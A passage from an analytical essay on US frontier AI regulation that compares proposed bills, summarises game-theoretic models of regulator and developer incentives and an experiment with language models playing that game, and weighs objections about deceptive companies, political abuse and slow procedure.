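In June 2026, companies could not tell whether a voluntary request was really an order. MONITOR would remove that source of confusion by requiring a licence, so everyone would know that approval is compulsory. But officials would then decide on every new model, which would give them more chances to favour one company or punish another. Schiff had earlier praised "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), although his bill relies on outside organisations for evaluations.

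The SAFE AI draft is the most ambitious proposal. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow or require human oversight of AI research. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so they would begin in June 2028 if Congress passed it in December 2026. The secretary's power to halt a model, which is the most severe sanction, would take effect almost immediately. For more than a year, the secretary could therefore halt models without the standards and resident evaluators that are supposed to inform that decision.

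The July FRONTIER Act gave companies the clearest protection against an arbitrary order, but the SAFE AI draft would give officials much better information about what companies are doing. Congress could do both by placing evaluators in companies and requiring the secretary to give written reasons, accept a hearing and let a suspension expire.

### What formal models predict

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a game with three groups. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, creators decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Members of each group tend to copy whoever is doing best. In the basic game, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforced the rules. Enforcement therefore only costs regulators money, and they stop enforcing no matter how harshly the rules punish unsafe creators.

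One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe creators. Let *x* be the share of users who trust AI, *y* the share of creators who comply and *z* the share of regulators who enforce. The reward is *b*, the cost of carrying out a punishment is *v*, and the general cost of enforcement is *c*. Safety costs a creator *k*, and punishment costs it *u*. Regulators do better by enforcing, and creators do better by complying, when

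$$x(1-y)(b-v)>c \qquad\text{and}\qquad uxz>k$$

In one simulation, *b* − *v* and *u* are both 1.5, while *c* and *k* are both 0.5. If all users trust AI, regulators enforce when more than a third of creators cheat, and creators comply when more than a third of regulators enforce. Behavior can then cycle. Cheating makes enforcement worthwhile, enforcement makes creators comply, and once few creators cheat, regulators enforce less and cheating returns.

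The other remedy is for users to trust AI only when its regulator has a good record. A regulator then loses its funding if it stops enforcing, even when every creator complies. In the simulations, a regulator receives a payoff of 4 when users adopt AI. When all creators are honest, a regulator that keeps enforcing gains 3.5 if enforcement costs 0.5, but loses 1 if it costs 5. Alalawi and colleagues therefore conclude that conditional trust works only when regulation is cheap enough. They think high costs are plausible for the largest models, because evaluators need expensive computing power and compete with developers for experts.

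These results depend on users being able to tell a good regulator from a bad one and to protect themselves by not using a system, but someone harmed by an engineered virus may never have used the model that helped make it. The regulator in the game also always knows who cheated, so rewarding it for each catch does no harm. A real official with the same incentive would have a reason to interpret ambiguous acts as violations. The game is a much better model of lazy regulators than of hostile attribution. Alalawi and colleagues note that it does not fully capture competition between developers and leaves out companies that move to places with weaker rules.

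*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested the game with language models. In each run, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large played the user, the developer and the regulator for one round or ten, with no communication between the roles. The models tended to be less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicted. Conditional trust, which had helped in the original game, seemed to make developers and regulators less cooperative overall. GPT-4o was generally more optimistic than Mistral Large.

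The difference between the two models is a good reason not to treat either as a stand-in for people. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have mixed the game's payoffs with what it had learned about real users, regulators and companies. If so, its distrust partly reflects what people had already written about AI. Both models are also old by late 2026 standards. The experiment is more useful as a warning about using AI agents to help with regulation, since whom an agent distrusts may depend on which company's model it runs on.

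In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model one company that builds a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The companies share the revenue, and both can invest in safety. In this model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe, because the first company knows that the second must meet the standard anyway and leaves it more of the safety work.

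In an invented example with no rule, the first company raises safety to 5 on some scale and the second then raises it to 7. If the government requires the second company to reach 6, the first stops at 2 and the second raises safety only to 6, one point lower than without the rule. In the model, a stronger standard that covers both companies can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

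This supports rules for the developers of general-purpose models, as in SB 53 and the federal proposals. But the model assumes that the regulator can measure safety on a single scale and reliably punish anyone who falls short, and evaluators and companies keep disputing measurement. The model also concerns where a rule applies, so it does not show that a weak rule for developers alone would backfire.

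### Objections

Cooperation may help the firms with the most to hide. A deceptive company can use protected reports and a patient regulator to gain immunity, time and a reputation for openness, while an honest company gains little from them because it has little to confess. A deceptive company can also treat inspectors well, and inspectors have often been slow to suspect firms that do.

Random checks can help keep cooperative oversight independent. Suppose a company would save $10 million by hiding a failed test, officials investigate a fifth of companies in depth each year, and an investigation has an even chance of finding the test. The company then has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, so the fine must exceed $100 million to make hiding the test unprofitable on average. SB 53's $1 million fine is far too small. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the maximum fine would exceed $100 million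 only if a violation lasted more than 100 days. Cooperation should also include access that a deceptive company would be reluctant to grant, such as letting evaluators choose at random which test records to open. These measures help little with dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

Others object that discretion invites political abuse. An official who can be lenient with an honest company can also favour a political donor or treat a critic harshly. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic shows that even a law with definitions and notice requirements may not prevent such abuse, since judges defer to the government on security and can take months to rule. A president who controls the evaluators, the licences and the emergency orders could pressure a developer without writing down a threat.

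The best protection is to divide these powers. The people who test a model should be able to publish their conclusions even if the official who decides on its release disagrees. Congress and the courts should see the reasons for each order, as the July FRONTIER Act required. State laws also give some protection, because California's attorney general can still act against a developer that has allies in the federal government. But a second overseer can be politically motivated too, and these protections work poorly if courts accept almost any reason that mentions national security.

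Fixed procedure may also be too slow. Three days passed between Fable's launch and its shutdown, whereas the July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days just to write several of its basic rules. By the time a regulator has published a threshold, taken comments and defended it in court, developers may have released several new generations of models. A company could also use every hearing to delay.

Emergency orders avoid much of the delay that hearings cause, because an official can act the same day and justify the decision afterwards. The hearing then takes place while the restriction is in force, which gives the company a reason to hurry. Regulators can also set the procedure in law while updating technical thresholds more often. But even a fast order cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, so those models have to be checked before release, against standards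 that officials have already written.
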